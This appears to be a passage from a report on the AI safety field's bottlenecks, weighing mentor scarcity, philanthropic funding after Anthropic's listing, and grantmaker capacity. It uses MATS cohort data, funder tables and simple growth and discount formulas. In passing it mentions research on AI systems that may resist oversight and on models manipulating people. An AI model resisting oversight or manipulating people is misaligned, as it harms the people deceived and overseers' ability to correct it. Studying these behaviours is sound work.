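A third study, Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), comes closest to the debate about talent and money. It compares the effects of the dismissals with those of Allied bombing, which destroyed university buildings and laboratories during the war. Losing 10 per cent of a department's scientists reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss lasted for decades. Losing 10 per cent of its facilities reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations at first, and departments recovered.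 Universities could rebuild a laboratory faster than they could replace a leading scientist. But money pays for more than buildings, and Waldinger did not measure what a department would have done with more money for salaries.

The closest historical parallel to an AI safety fellowship is a programme that the US National Institutes of Health ran during the Vietnam War. Young doctors could spend two or three years in its laboratories instead of doing ordinary military service. In *Long-Term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*, Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness (2021) followed 3,075 doctors who applied between 1965 and 1975, and compared participants with similar applicants who passed a first screening but did not get a place. Participants were twice as likely to take up a research-focused job afterwards. Over their careers, they published more, received more citations and won more grants.

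The main weakness is that the selectors may have spotted promise that the records don't show. If so, some of the apparent benefit of training came from choosing good candidates. AI safety fellowships face the same problem when they advertise their alumni's success, and they are also far shorter than this training.

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and Protégé Success in STEM Fields*, tried to separate the effect of a mentor's teaching from that of the mentor's fame. Using data on nearly 40,000 scientists, they took students whose mentors won major prizes only after training them, and matched them with students whose mentors had similar records and reputations at the time. The future prizewinners' students were two to four times as likely to win prizes themselves, enter the US National Academy of Sciences or become exceptionally well cited. The most successful students worked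 on their own topics and wrote only a small share of their papers with their mentors.

This is also a correlation. Future prizewinners may attract or pick better students in ways that publication records don't capture. Still, studies with different weaknesses all find that a very good supervisor has a large and lasting effect, and they support the case that mentors are scarce more firmly than Teichman's interviews do. But they mostly measure the value of excellent supervisors, and a field could have few of those even if it had many willing mentors.

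### How fast mentors can multiply

If each senior can guide only so many juniors, the field can grow in the long run only as fast as its supply of seniors. Four numbers determine the fastest rate at which it can produce them itself: the fellows each mentor trains in a year (f), the share of fellows who become mentors (s), the years this takes (T) and the share of mentors who leave each year (d). The yearly growth rate g then satisfies

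g = s · f / (1 + g)^T − d

The division by (1 + g)^T is there because today's new mentors trained T years ago, when there were fewer mentors to train them.

Suppose that each mentor trains two fellows a year, a fifth of fellows become mentors after three years, and 5 per cent of mentors leave each year. The equation then gives annual growth of about 19 per cent. At that rate, for every 100 mentors today there were about 60 three years ago. Those 60 trained 120 fellows that year, of whom 24 now become mentors. Five of the 100 leave, so the total rises to 119.

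The ratio of two fellows per mentor matches MATS's winter 2024–25 cohort, but the other values are guesses. MATS reports that three-quarters of its pre-2026 alumni work in the field, but nobody has published the share who go on to supervise others. The table shows how much each guess affects the result.

| Assumption changed | Growth in mentors per year | Years to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 13 |
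| A tenth of fellows become mentors, not a fifth | 10% | 24 |
| Two-fifths of fellows become mentors | 31% | 9 |
| Fellows become mentors after one year | 27% | 10 |
| Fellows become mentors after six years | 14% | 18 |
| The field also recruits one outsider a year per ten mentors | 25% | 10 |

Kidd wants the field to grow by a factor of 10 to 100 in eight years. Tenfold growth in that time requires 33 per cent a year, which none of these changes would achieve alone. Doubling the share who become mentors and cutting the wait to one year would together raise growth to 49 per cent a year. Hundredfold growth requires 78 per cent a year, which looks out of reach unless the field recruits large numbers of experienced researchers from elsewhere.

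Kidd puts actual growth in the number of working researchers at about 25 per cent a year, close to what McAleese's headcounts imply for technical staff. That is a little faster than the 19 per cent in the starting case, so either the guesses behind that case are too pessimistic or experienced people are arriving from other fields. Both are plausible. Machine learning is a much larger field, and a professor who moves from it into AI safety can supervise students almost at once.

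The calculation also depends on what counts as a mentor. SPAR, the part-time remote programme, looks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late-stage doctoral student or someone who has completed MATS. It doesn't require previous mentoring experience, and mentors can commit as little as two hours a week. Kidd told Haimes that many MATS fellows mentor at SPAR or a similar programme during MATS or soon afterwards. Fellows can become this kind of mentor almost immediately, and if half of all fellows did, the number of such mentors could nearly double every year.

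At two fellows per mentor, roughly 2,300 research fellows a year would need about 1,150 mentors. That is about the size of the whole workforce in McAleese's 2025 count, including operations staff. Either some mentors take far more than two fellows a year or many mentors are fairly junior. Using junior mentors lets fellowships expand quickly, but these mentors are not the senior people employers told Teichman they lacked.

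### Eighty places for 223 scholars

MATS has had many applications from would-be mentors, which would be surprising if mentors were the main limit. For its winter 2024–25 cohort, it expected to take 80 scholars, as it then called its fellows, but 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 scholars in total. The number of mentor applicants rose to 115 for summer 2025, and Kidd told Haimes that 275 applied for summer 2026.

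MATS has become much choosier about mentors as a result. It accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022, but 44 per cent for winter 2024–25, 27 per cent for winter 2026 and about 20 per cent for summer 2026. Over the same years it added mentors much faster than fellows, going from 7 mentors on its *Summer 2022* page to 100 in its *Summer 2026* announcement.

| Cohort | Mentors | Fellows | Fellows per mentor |
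|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 7 | 31 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 20 | 63 | 3.2 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 38 | 77 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2026 | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |

The last row probably overstates the change, since research groups now take on fellows jointly and MATS may list every member of a group as a mentor. Even so, a programme short of mentors would be giving each mentor more fellows.

Defenders of the scarcity view can reply that many people are willing to mentor but few are good at it. MATS had 12 advisers rate mentor applicants from 1 to 10. It generally accepted those who averaged 7 or more and chose some of those between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. It took 11 of 18 applicants in oversight and control but only 7 of 24 in interpretability. In another MATS survey, alumni who had gained less from their mentors had generally worked with mentors who had little time or less mentoring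 experience. But more alumni rated their peers as the most valuable part of the programme or a significant one (82 per cent) than said the same of mentorship (72 per cent).

The acceptance rate doesn't show how many applicants were good enough, because MATS set its cut-offs partly to end up with 80 scholars. With twice as many places, it would have accepted lower scores. Kidd's estimate is more direct. He says that at least 100, and perhaps 150, of the mentors MATS turned away were above its standard of excellence, and that he passed their names to other programmes. It is not clear whether he meant one round or several years. In the same interview, he called mentorship the main bottleneck in AI safety, which is hard to reconcile with having so many excellent mentors to refer elsewhere.

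A small piece of evidence from winter 2024–25 supports the scarcity view. Some mentors took fewer scholars than MATS offered them, so MATS gave more to other mentors and turned to its waiting list. It still finished with 77 scholars, three short of its target. Three unfilled places are weak evidence, and late changes are hard to organise, but the shortfall suggests that requests for 223 scholars overstated how many the mentors could take.

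Another reason to discount the requests is that mentors get skilled help for free. MATS pays and houses the fellows, buys their computing time and gives them a research manager. SPAR openly offers mentors help with their own projects. Many researchers who would take three free assistants for a summer would not, or could not, employ three juniors for years. A fellow whose work is poor leaves when the program ends, while an employer has to keep supervising a weak hire or dismiss them.

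This difference explains most of the apparent contradiction between Teichman's interviews and the many mentor applications MATS receives. For short fellowships, places seem scarcer than acceptable mentors. Funding the 143 scholars whom mentors requested beyond the expected 80 would cost about $6 million, before housing and staff, at the rates MATS advertises for summer 2027 ($19,200 in stipend and $24,000 in computing per fellow). For permanent jobs, a shortage of people who can lead a team is more believable, though the best evidence for it comes from employers' accounts of their own hiring.

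MATS could test how much mentor quality matters near its cut-off for selecting mentors. It could assign fellows to some mentor applicants who score just below the cut-off, and compare those fellows' later work with that of fellows whose mentors scored just above it. If the two groups did equally well, MATS would know that it had been turning away good mentors for lack of places.

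## The case that money is still scarce

MATS could have taken more fellows with more money, so its shortage of places may be due to a lack of funds. But donors gave far more to AI safety in 2026 than ever before, and anyone who thinks money still limits the research has to explain why that was not enough.

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It was on course to pass $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed as much as in all of 2025. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (2026) expected about $1 billion for AI from Good Ventures, plus more from dozens of other donors whom Coefficient Giving advises. In a Coefficient Giving hiring notice from spring 2026, a similar sum covered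 both AI and catastrophic biological risks, so the plan seems to have grown during the year.

The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for people who seek or make grants, lists the other main funders:

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1,000m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m |
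| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20m |
| Smaller funds | about $20m | about $20m |
| Total | about $550m | about $1,800m |

Many of these figures are best guesses. The estimate for Longview is double a half-year figure. The estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, is extrapolated from $130 million in grants. Some money is counted twice because funders on the list give to one another. Even so, philanthropic spending on AI safety probably tripled in a year. Coefficient Giving's share fell from about 70 to about 55 per cent.

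### What Anthropic's listing has and has not delivered

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The offer price of $83 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three ways some of that wealth may reach charities.

| Source | Approximate value | When donors can use it | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven founders' pledges to give away 80% of their shares | $112bn at the offer price | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 | The pledges have no legal force, and the founders have not settled amounts or recipients |
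| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5% of the company | $74bn at $87.64 a share | No timetable yet | Anthropic has not fixed the fund's purposes |
| Shares pledged by employees, with the company's matching gifts | $76bn at $95 a share | Mostly from spring 2027 | Donors can leave the money in donor-advised funds, which have no annual payout requirement |

The value of the fund, the employees' pledges and the match moves with the share price. Together they lost about $12 billion on paper between the first day of trading and the following Monday. That is more than six times what all the funders in the bulletin expected to give to AI safety in 2026.

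Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, found that global health and animal welfare charities are preparing for a share of it. Anthropic has mentioned work on AI's effects on jobs as one possible use of its fund, and Bradley Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that the company plans to keep doing its safety research in-house.

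Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that Anthropic and OpenAI would together create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, discussed with the chief executive, Alexander Berger, what would happen if donors spent a tenth of that each year, or about $37 billion. If even a twentieth of this annual giving went to AI safety, it would double the field's current philanthropic income. It is therefore hard to argue that money will be scarce throughout the next decade. The serious arguments are that it is scarce now, or that certain groups can't get it.

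### Work that the largest funder avoids

In December 2024 a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, who had just helped choose its grants, said that Good Ventures provided more than half of the field's philanthropic money but had stopped supporting several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks and research on whether digital minds can suffer. Many think tanks outside the United States didn't want to look dependent on an American donor. The recommender guessed that groups in these categories could get only about a quarter of the available money and faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher.

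A funding bar is the least good per dollar that a funder will accept from a grant. Suppose the bar at other funders was twice as high as at Good Ventures. If Good Ventures ruled out a think tank because of its politics or location, the think tank would then get nothing, even if it was expected to do 1.5 times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' weakest grantees.

By the bulletin's figures, AI safety money from outside Coefficient Giving has since risen from about $150 million in 2025 to about $800 million in 2026. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) announces a new platform that lets donors share the cost of projects that several of them like. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz were among its first funders, and Habryka expected them and others to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round, with further rounds every three months. The platform accepts individuals, companies and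 lobbying groups as well as charities.

These changes have probably made it easier for excluded groups to get funding, but how much easier depends on whether the new donors' preferences differ from those of existing funders. One campaigner for independent giving complained in 2026 that donors who pool their money through advisers such as Longview end up backing the same safe choices as everyone else.

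The closest thing to a later estimate of the gap comes from Coefficient Giving itself. In October 2025, *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* put the opportunities that it recommended to outside donors at two to five times the cost-effectiveness of Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Part of the reason is that many grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. If a group lets one funder supply at most a share s of its budget, every outside dollar makes room for

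s / (1 − s)

dollars from that funder. With s at one half, a dollar makes room for another dollar, and with s at a third it makes room for 50 cents. The extra money isn't free, since Good Ventures would otherwise have spent it elsewhere. The match adds value only if the group is better than whatever Good Ventures would have funded instead.

The two-to-five figure overstates the gap between the bars. Coefficient Giving was trying to attract donors, and it compared opportunities good enough to show a new donor with the weakest grants Good Ventures still makes. In the same appeal, Coefficient Giving notes that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to climate change in 2023 as to AI safety in 2024. On the bulletin's estimate for 2026, the ratio is closer to five to eight. In any case, a donor can learn little from the size of another cause's budget about what the next dollar for AI safety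 would achieve.

### Lobbying money

American donors can deduct gifts to ordinary charities, known as 501(c)(3) organisations, but these charities may do only limited lobbying. 501(c)(4) groups may lobby freely, but their donors get no deduction. Good Ventures, as a private foundation, cannot pay for political campaigns and can do little to support lobbying groups. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares in its Public Benefit Fund for lobbying or political giving.

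A person who works on AI safety policy responded in 2026 by calling for "unhobbled" donors, who would give up the tax deduction, put their names to public campaigns and make grants quickly and directly instead of through pooled funds. Each donor can give an American election candidate only about $7,000 directly, so a group of modest donors can give more this way than one billionaire can.

Lobbying does have some large backers. In 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. That is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to spend in total. The gift may not reassure campaigners who want stricter rules than Anthropic does. But this shortage is of money for politics, so it gives little support to the claim that AI safety research lacks funds. Another writer who wants more money for lobbying described the research charities as "flush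 with money".

### Small and new groups

Coefficient Giving's published AI safety grants for 2025 averaged about $1.8 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, which often gave projects their first grant, has made more than 820 grants since 2017 worth just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each, according to its parent organisation, EA Funds. In 2026 Coefficient Giving gave over four times that total to one new organisation, Resolution, which does alignment research under Geoffrey Irving.

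The Long-Term Future Fund announced in 2026 that it was closing. One of its managers explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that few other funders supported AI safety in 2017, but several now make many grants for technical research, career changes and policy. The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million, and EA Funds believes it could use several times more.

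For some of these projects, how quickly a grant arrives matters as much as its size. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants of between $63,000 and $500,000. One paid a team at Apart Research to spend six months testing whether AI models manipulate people. The aim was to give European regulators usable measures by 2 August, when they gained enforcement powers, so a grant that took half a year to approve would have come too late.

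Large funders can also move fast. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, though, and an unknown founder can't offer that kind of reassurance.

Newcomers may well struggle to get a first grant, but the sums involved are small. Manifund, BlueDot and the Long-Term Future Fund together account for about $13 million a year in the bulletin. Coefficient Giving could double that with 4 per cent of what it committed in August 2026, so the size of its budget isn't what stops it.

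### How many good proposals go unfunded

The most direct test of whether money is short is whether funders reject proposals that are good enough to fund. Britain's AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions for its Alignment Project, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff shortlisted 101 after judging their relevance, feasibility and teams, and reviewers then chose 60. The project had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

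The 7.5 per cent acceptance rate does not by itself show a severe shortage of money, because the institute rejected seven in eight applicants at the first stage, where it was judging quality. The 41 proposals it shortlisted but did not fund are more likely to include good work lost for lack of money. Funding all 41 at the average grant, which was at most £450,000, would have cost about £18 million. Some of them were presumably weak, but the institute may also have left good proposals off the shortlist to suit its budget. Applicants who hoped to try again have had to wait. The institute first promised another round for summer 2026, but later said on its page for *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme that year was unlikely.

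Each recommender at the Survival and Flourishing Fund draws a curve for every applicant that shows how the value of another dollar falls as the grant grows. The fund's software uses these curves to divide the money, so it can also calculate who would have received more from a larger budget. The fund distributed $34.92 million in 2025. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists more than 50 projects that would have shared another $15 million, mostly in amounts below $300,000. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, would have received the most, at $1.21 million.

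This shows that the recommenders could have used 43 per cent more money. The fund did not publish the curves, so it is unclear how much good they expected the extra money to do. By construction, they valued each extra dollar less than the dollars they had already assigned.

Coefficient Giving also turns down good work. It expects to "keep saying no to many proposals, even good ones", and in March 2026 Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that funding across its causes fell well short of the opportunities. When a commenter who has made grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, Muehlhauser gave four general reasons why good groups still have gaps:

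- They want money from several sources, and money from other funders is scarcer.
- They could do some good with more, but not enough to clear Coefficient Giving's bar.
- They received a grant recently, and staff can't keep checking whether they need more.
- They are waiting for staff to look at their request.

Only the first two concern money, while the other two concern grantmakers' time, which Coefficient Giving calls the main limit on its growth. It also reports in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that the largest gaps remain mainly because nobody sends a promising application.

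Together, the 41 British proposals, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list and the commenter's five organisations come to less than $100 million, around 5 per cent of what philanthropists expected to spend on AI safety in 2026. That backlog is small for a field said to be short of money.

It is probably an underestimate, however, because organisations ask for what they think they can get. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's staff encouraged their best grantees to propose bigger plans, and the requests grew. Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that may resist oversight, received $36 million in November 2025. By autumn 2026 Coefficient Giving's grantmakers had recommended more than $70 million for it over two years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is roughly tripling its capacity with a $68 million grant.

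A Coefficient Giving grantmaker also judged that the impact per dollar of the organization's technical grants stayed about the same in 2025 while their volume more than tripled. If so, the field was far from the point where extra money stops being useful. But the grantmaker was assessing their own team's choices, and few of the funded projects can have produced much by then.

### What a year's delay costs

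Money that arrives in 2028 may be worth much less than money spent in 2026. Organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use a large grant well, and governments may settle their AI policies before new groups have earned their trust. Powerful AI may also arrive before the later money can be used, in which case some safety research would come too late.

A simple formula shows how much these risks matter. Let h be the chance each year that the money comes too late to help, and r the return from investing it in the meantime. A dollar held for t years is then worth

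[(1 + r) · (1 − h)]^t

of a dollar spent today. If h is 20 per cent and r is 7 per cent, a dollar held for two years is worth 73 cents. To make waiting worthwhile, a donor would need a return above h/(1 − h), or 25 per cent a year. Someone holding Anthropic shares might hope for that, but could also lose a great deal.

Money given later does even less good if other donors arrive in the meantime. If annual spending on AI safety doubles by 2028, and the last dollar then does half as much good because donors have already funded the best projects, the 73 cents fall to 37. A dollar given now would then be worth nearly three times as much as one held back.

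All these values are guesses, but they show a tension in the argument for giving early. If h were only 5 per cent, waiting two years would not by itself make a dollar less valuable, but a dollar given after the wait would still lose half its value because of the new donors. The reason to give early would then be that money will soon stop being scarce.

The formula also doesn't account for the risk that the new money never comes. Groups that expanded in 2022 relying on FTX's promises had to find other funding or shrink. Anthropic is a very different company, but its founders' pledges are revocable, and a group that hires in 2026 expecting gifts in 2027 is taking a similar risk.

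### Computing power and experienced staff

Money for beginners isn't scarce in absolute terms. At MATS's rate of $43,200 per fellow, which excludes housing and staff, $1 billion would fund about 23,000 fellowships, ten times as many as the whole field offered in 2026.

Established research costs far more. If an experienced researcher costs $300,000 a year in salary and overheads, $1 billion pays for about 3,300 people for a year, more than most estimates of the entire field. If competitive pay and heavy computing raise the cost to $1 million each, it pays for only 1,000. Coefficient Giving now encourages grantees to budget for more computing and higher salaries. High pay elsewhere also makes its own hiring harder, because some of its candidates could earn millions of dollars a year in safety jobs at AI companies.

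This is the best reason to think a billion dollars a year may be too little for technical research. It holds only if extra spending produces more or better research, not just higher pay for people who would have done the work anyway.

### Whether a partial shortage is a shortage of money

If donors had no restrictions on what they could fund, they would move money to the groups that lacked it, and a local shortage could not last. Restrictions prevent some of that movement, but less than they seem to. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of groups that deserved more money in 2025 includes MATS and FAR.AI, both of which Good Ventures is willing to support. If Good Ventures gave these two all the money they could use, the fund could spend its own money on groups that Good Ventures avoids. More money from a restricted donor therefore helps the groups it excludes too, until unrestricted donors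 have no grants left that it would take over.

The evidence from late 2026 does not show a general shortage of money for mainstream technical research. More money would help, especially with computing, but Coefficient Giving has tripled its giving and names staff time as its main limit. The case for scarcity is much stronger for lobbying groups, unproven founders and organisations that need a donor of a particular political leaning or nationality.

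Funding may stay scarce longest for groups that test or criticise the AI companies, because much of the new wealth is effectively unavailable to them. METR would compromise its independence by taking money from the OpenAI Foundation, and a group that assesses Anthropic's models has a similar reason to refuse gifts from Anthropic's founders.

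## The case that people, projects and money fail to find one another

Coefficient Giving has more money for AI safety than its staff have time to give away. Yet unproven founders struggle to get a first grant, and some employers with funded positions read hundreds of applications and hire nobody. Some people in the field conclude that the researchers, projects and money already exist, but that too few people can judge them and bring them together.

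If people, projects and money fail to find one another, the field has a matching friction. But judging people and projects is a skill, and where matches fail because few people have it, the underlying problem is a shortage of talent in a job that most people overlook.

### The puzzle of 2019

The 2019 forum post *EA is vetting-constrained* argued that the effective altruism movement had this problem. Donors had billions of dollars, yet many able people could not find work in the movement. The writer guessed that at least 10 to 20 young organisations would gladly use the money to hire them. These organisations lacked funding either because grantmakers thought they were not good enough, or because grantmakers had no time to assess them and gave to established groups as the safer choice.

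The writer, who posted anonymously to protect colleagues' chances of funding, thought both were true but stressed the lack of time. One start-up reached the interview stage with a funder, which then rejected it, explaining that it lacked the expertise to evaluate such projects and so relied heavily on references. Another start-up approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which promised an answer in November, then in December, then after the holidays, and had still not given one.

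These stories don't show whether the start-ups were any good. The post's better argument was that established groups were getting most of the money, and that it would be surprising if every one of them did more good with an extra dollar than any new group would.

Several grantmakers replied. A manager of the EA Meta Fund, which paid for work to build the effective altruism movement, had received fewer applications than expected and had time to spare. The fund accepted about a quarter of them and confidently rejected half. The rest were borderline, and looking harder at them only confirmed the manager's first impressions. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) said that funders had already made the easy grants. The remaining ones took more work because someone had to check a confusing case, advise an inexperienced team or find the project in the first place. A third commenter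 thought that senior experts' time was the scarcest resource. Grantmakers consult these experts on difficult proposals, so hiring more grantmakers would help less than people expected.

The last two replies weaken the case that poor matching alone is the problem. A founder with a vague idea does not yet have a project for a funder to overlook, and if only a few senior experts can judge a proposal, the field is short of experts. Another reader pointed out that the need for vetting depends on the funder's standards, ranging from none for a funder that would accept anything to an endless amount for one with impossibly high standards.

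### Too few people to spend the money

By 2026 donors were giving far more to AI safety, and grantmakers themselves were arguing that people, projects and money fail to find one another. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, or perhaps 70 to 90 if programme leaders and advisers are included. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. If philanthropists give the $1.8 billion that the funder bulletin expected for 2026, each of the 30 to 60 will be responsible for $30 million to $60 million on average. For the same number of grantmakers, the 2025 total works out at $9 million to $18 million each.

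Hazell had just spent two and a half years at Coefficient Giving, where he regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. He says even an excellent proposal needs a grantmaker to argue for it, because the executive who approves the grant has not spent months studying the area. He also expects donors to give more once they can rely on someone to find and check good projects.

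Coefficient Giving's staff grew more slowly than its budget. By Hazell's rough count, the number of programme staff working on catastrophic risks rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, or about 26 to 36 per cent a year. Its commitments to AI safety doubled in 2025 alone. Some teams have grown faster recently. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of the field's published writing on hiring, reports that Coefficient Giving's technical team tripled in a year and that Longview went from 4 grantmakers to 10. But the bulletin's estimate of Longview's giving rose almost sixfold over roughly the same period.

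In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, he added, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

That missing hire costs the field less than $30 million, because the money is delayed, not lost. With the same guesses as before, a 20 per cent yearly chance that money comes too late and a 7 per cent return, $30 million held for a year does as much good as $25.7 million spent now. The $4.3 million loss is still many times a grantmaker's likely salary, though it disappears if the yearly chance is only 5 per cent. How badly the field needs grantmakers therefore depends partly on how soon powerful AI will arrive and on whether the backlog of unspent money is ever granted.

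### Looking for founders instead of waiting for them

Passive grantmakers judge the proposals they receive, while active grantmakers decide what the field lacks, design a project to supply it and recruit someone to run it. Muehlhauser listed dozens of projects that he wanted someone to start, including a credible scorecard of AI companies' conduct and more specialised outside auditors.

The method can also work with existing organisations. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* describes how Hazell suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, start a fellowship in practical policy skills. The institute had already considered one, but his advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead.

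Active grantmaking makes most sense if good ideas and good founders rarely come together by themselves. Suppose that out of 1,000 people interested in AI safety, 100 have a good idea for a project and 100 could run one well. If the two abilities are unrelated, only about ten people have both. A funder that waits for complete applications will see at most about ten good ones, but if it collected ideas and founders separately, it could in principle start a hundred projects. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, tries something like this. It pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes, whether or not the writer wants to run the project, and then helps to find a leader and a funder.

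A founder may do worse with someone else's idea. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post, who had worked on starting new organisations, thought that starting one yourself was usually better than getting other people to start two. The commenter argued that a vision is hard to pass on, and that anyone talented enough to carry it out is probably already doing something just as useful.

Some of the examples are still true frictions. According to an 80,000 Hours guide, a grantmaker once travelled abroad and persuaded a researcher to leave a corporate job and help run an AI safety organisation. The researcher and the post both existed, but they needed someone to introduce them. In another case, two researchers who were leaving a major AI company wanted to start an organisation but had other offers. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving thinks a slower decision would probably have lost them. Coefficient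 Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, and the guide's author used to work there, so the people reporting these cases have a reason to choose ones that reflect well on the funder.

Active grantmaking also adds to the staff shortage. Muehlhauser says it takes far more work per dollar than judging applications or renewing grants, and that his organisation closed an open call for proposals to make time for it. Potential applicants lost a route to funding because grantmakers expected to do more good elsewhere.

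It is hard to check whether they were right. Aaron Scher, another commenter, thought that the field had plenty of money and few strong applicants. In that case, more grantmakers would help only if active grantmaking worked, and he had seen no evidence that justified confidence in it. Hazell says that many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to describe. That may well be true, but outsiders then have only a handful of anecdotes to judge by.

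### Known groups that still lack money

In a comment, the blogger Scott Alexander named five organisations with room for more money and asked Muehlhauser why they still had funding gaps if money was going unspent. His list included METR, MATS and Apollo, which every funder in the field knows well, so Coefficient Giving would need no effort to find them.

He also posed a dilemma about the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people, sometimes including Alexander, for a month or two to investigate applicants and divide millions of dollars among them. If these part-timers choose well, the work cannot be so hard, and Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too. If they choose badly, the fund does harm and should stop.

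Muehlhauser gave four reasons for such gaps, but only the two about staff time describe a friction. Even in those two cases, taking longer to top up a group that already has a large grant probably does less damage than taking longer to answer a founder who has no funding. Another reader noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the five, mostly within the past year.

Muehlhauser responded to the dilemma by saying that the Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses among applications, while most of the extra time he hoped to gain by hiring staff would go into strategy and active grantmaking. The distinction is fair, but it means the new hires would do little to shorten the queue.

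He also said that he sometimes had specific information that made him doubt a group the fund had supported. A reader suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the fund which of his reasons applied to each applicant. Without that, another funder cannot tell whether Coefficient Giving judged a proposal to be bad or never got round to it. 80,000 Hours warns new grantmakers that the proposals still looking for money include those that other funders rejected for good reason, a problem economists call adverse selection. Where Coefficient Giving has already judged a proposal, a few emails sharing its reasons with other funders might do as much good as another grantmaker.

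### More grantmakers or quicker grants

Marcus Abramovitch, who also replied to Muehlhauser, doubted that the field was short of grantmakers. He projected that about 1,400 people worked on AI safety in 2026 and used a figure of 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker. If the average organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker would look after fewer than three organisations. Many of the 1,400 also work for companies or governments and need no grants, and renewing a grant should take less effort than making a first one.

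A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied to Abramovitch that he should have counted the people who could work on AI safety if someone funded them. Grantmakers spend much of their time bringing such people in, and even a renewal can involve long discussions of a group's plans. Abramovitch thought that number would be of little use, because almost anyone could work on AI safety with enough money. He added that if good projects were scarcer than money, perhaps some of the grantmakers should run projects instead.

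His ratio can't settle the question, because someone who renews grants to ten established groups and someone who spends six months recruiting a founder each count as one grantmaker. One grantmaker for every 28 workers is plenty for renewals but may be too few for starting organisations. It would be better to compare what one more person would achieve as a grantmaker with what the same person would achieve in research or as a founder, but nobody in the exchange attempted this.

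Other commenters asked why funders did not spend less time investigating each grant. Suppose a grantmaker has 1,800 hours a year for investigations. They pick a good project 80% of the time after a careful 60-hour investigation, and 60% of the time after a quick 20-hour one.

| | Careful | Quick |
|---|---|---|
| Grants made in a year | 30 | 90 |
| Good grants | 24 | 54 |
| Bad grants | 6 | 36 |
| Net result if bad grants only waste money | 24 | 54 |
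| Net result if a bad grant does as much harm as a good one does good | 18 | 18 |

Quick grants are clearly better than slow ones when money is idle and the worst outcome is waste. They lose that advantage if bad grants do harm, for example by funding a campaign that turns politicians against safety rules. A commenter who wanted funders to be careful cited Coefficient Giving's early grant to OpenAI, which he thought looked terrible in hindsight. Even small grants also require legal and administrative work. The case for speed is therefore strongest for projects that could fail without hurting anyone, which probably describes most small research grants better than it describes political advocacy.

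As far as Hazell could tell in June 2026, grantmakers were already investigating grants less rigorously than they had a year earlier.

### Why funders don't just hire

Muehlhauser extended the deadline for his hiring round because too few people had applied. A month later, a forum user posted what appeared to be the rejection email from that round, which covered jobs in both AI and biological risks. According to the email, the round drew more than 1,500 applications.

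Coefficient Giving's explanation amounts to a mismatch between the level of the applicants and the level the jobs require. Muehlhauser says that his organisation often hires fewer people in a round than it planned because it won't lower its bar. According to the email, the successful candidates already knew the field, proposed promising projects and reasoned well under uncertainty. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports one grantmaker's view that few people have all the traits the job needs, and that experienced people who do are usually too valuable elsewhere to move.

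The skill may be less rare than this suggests. Muehlhauser says that general grantmaking jobs often suit people straight out of university, and names four colleagues hired at about that stage who directed large sums within 18 months. A reader replied that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford. Even so, several years of experience in AI safety can't be essential if they managed without it.

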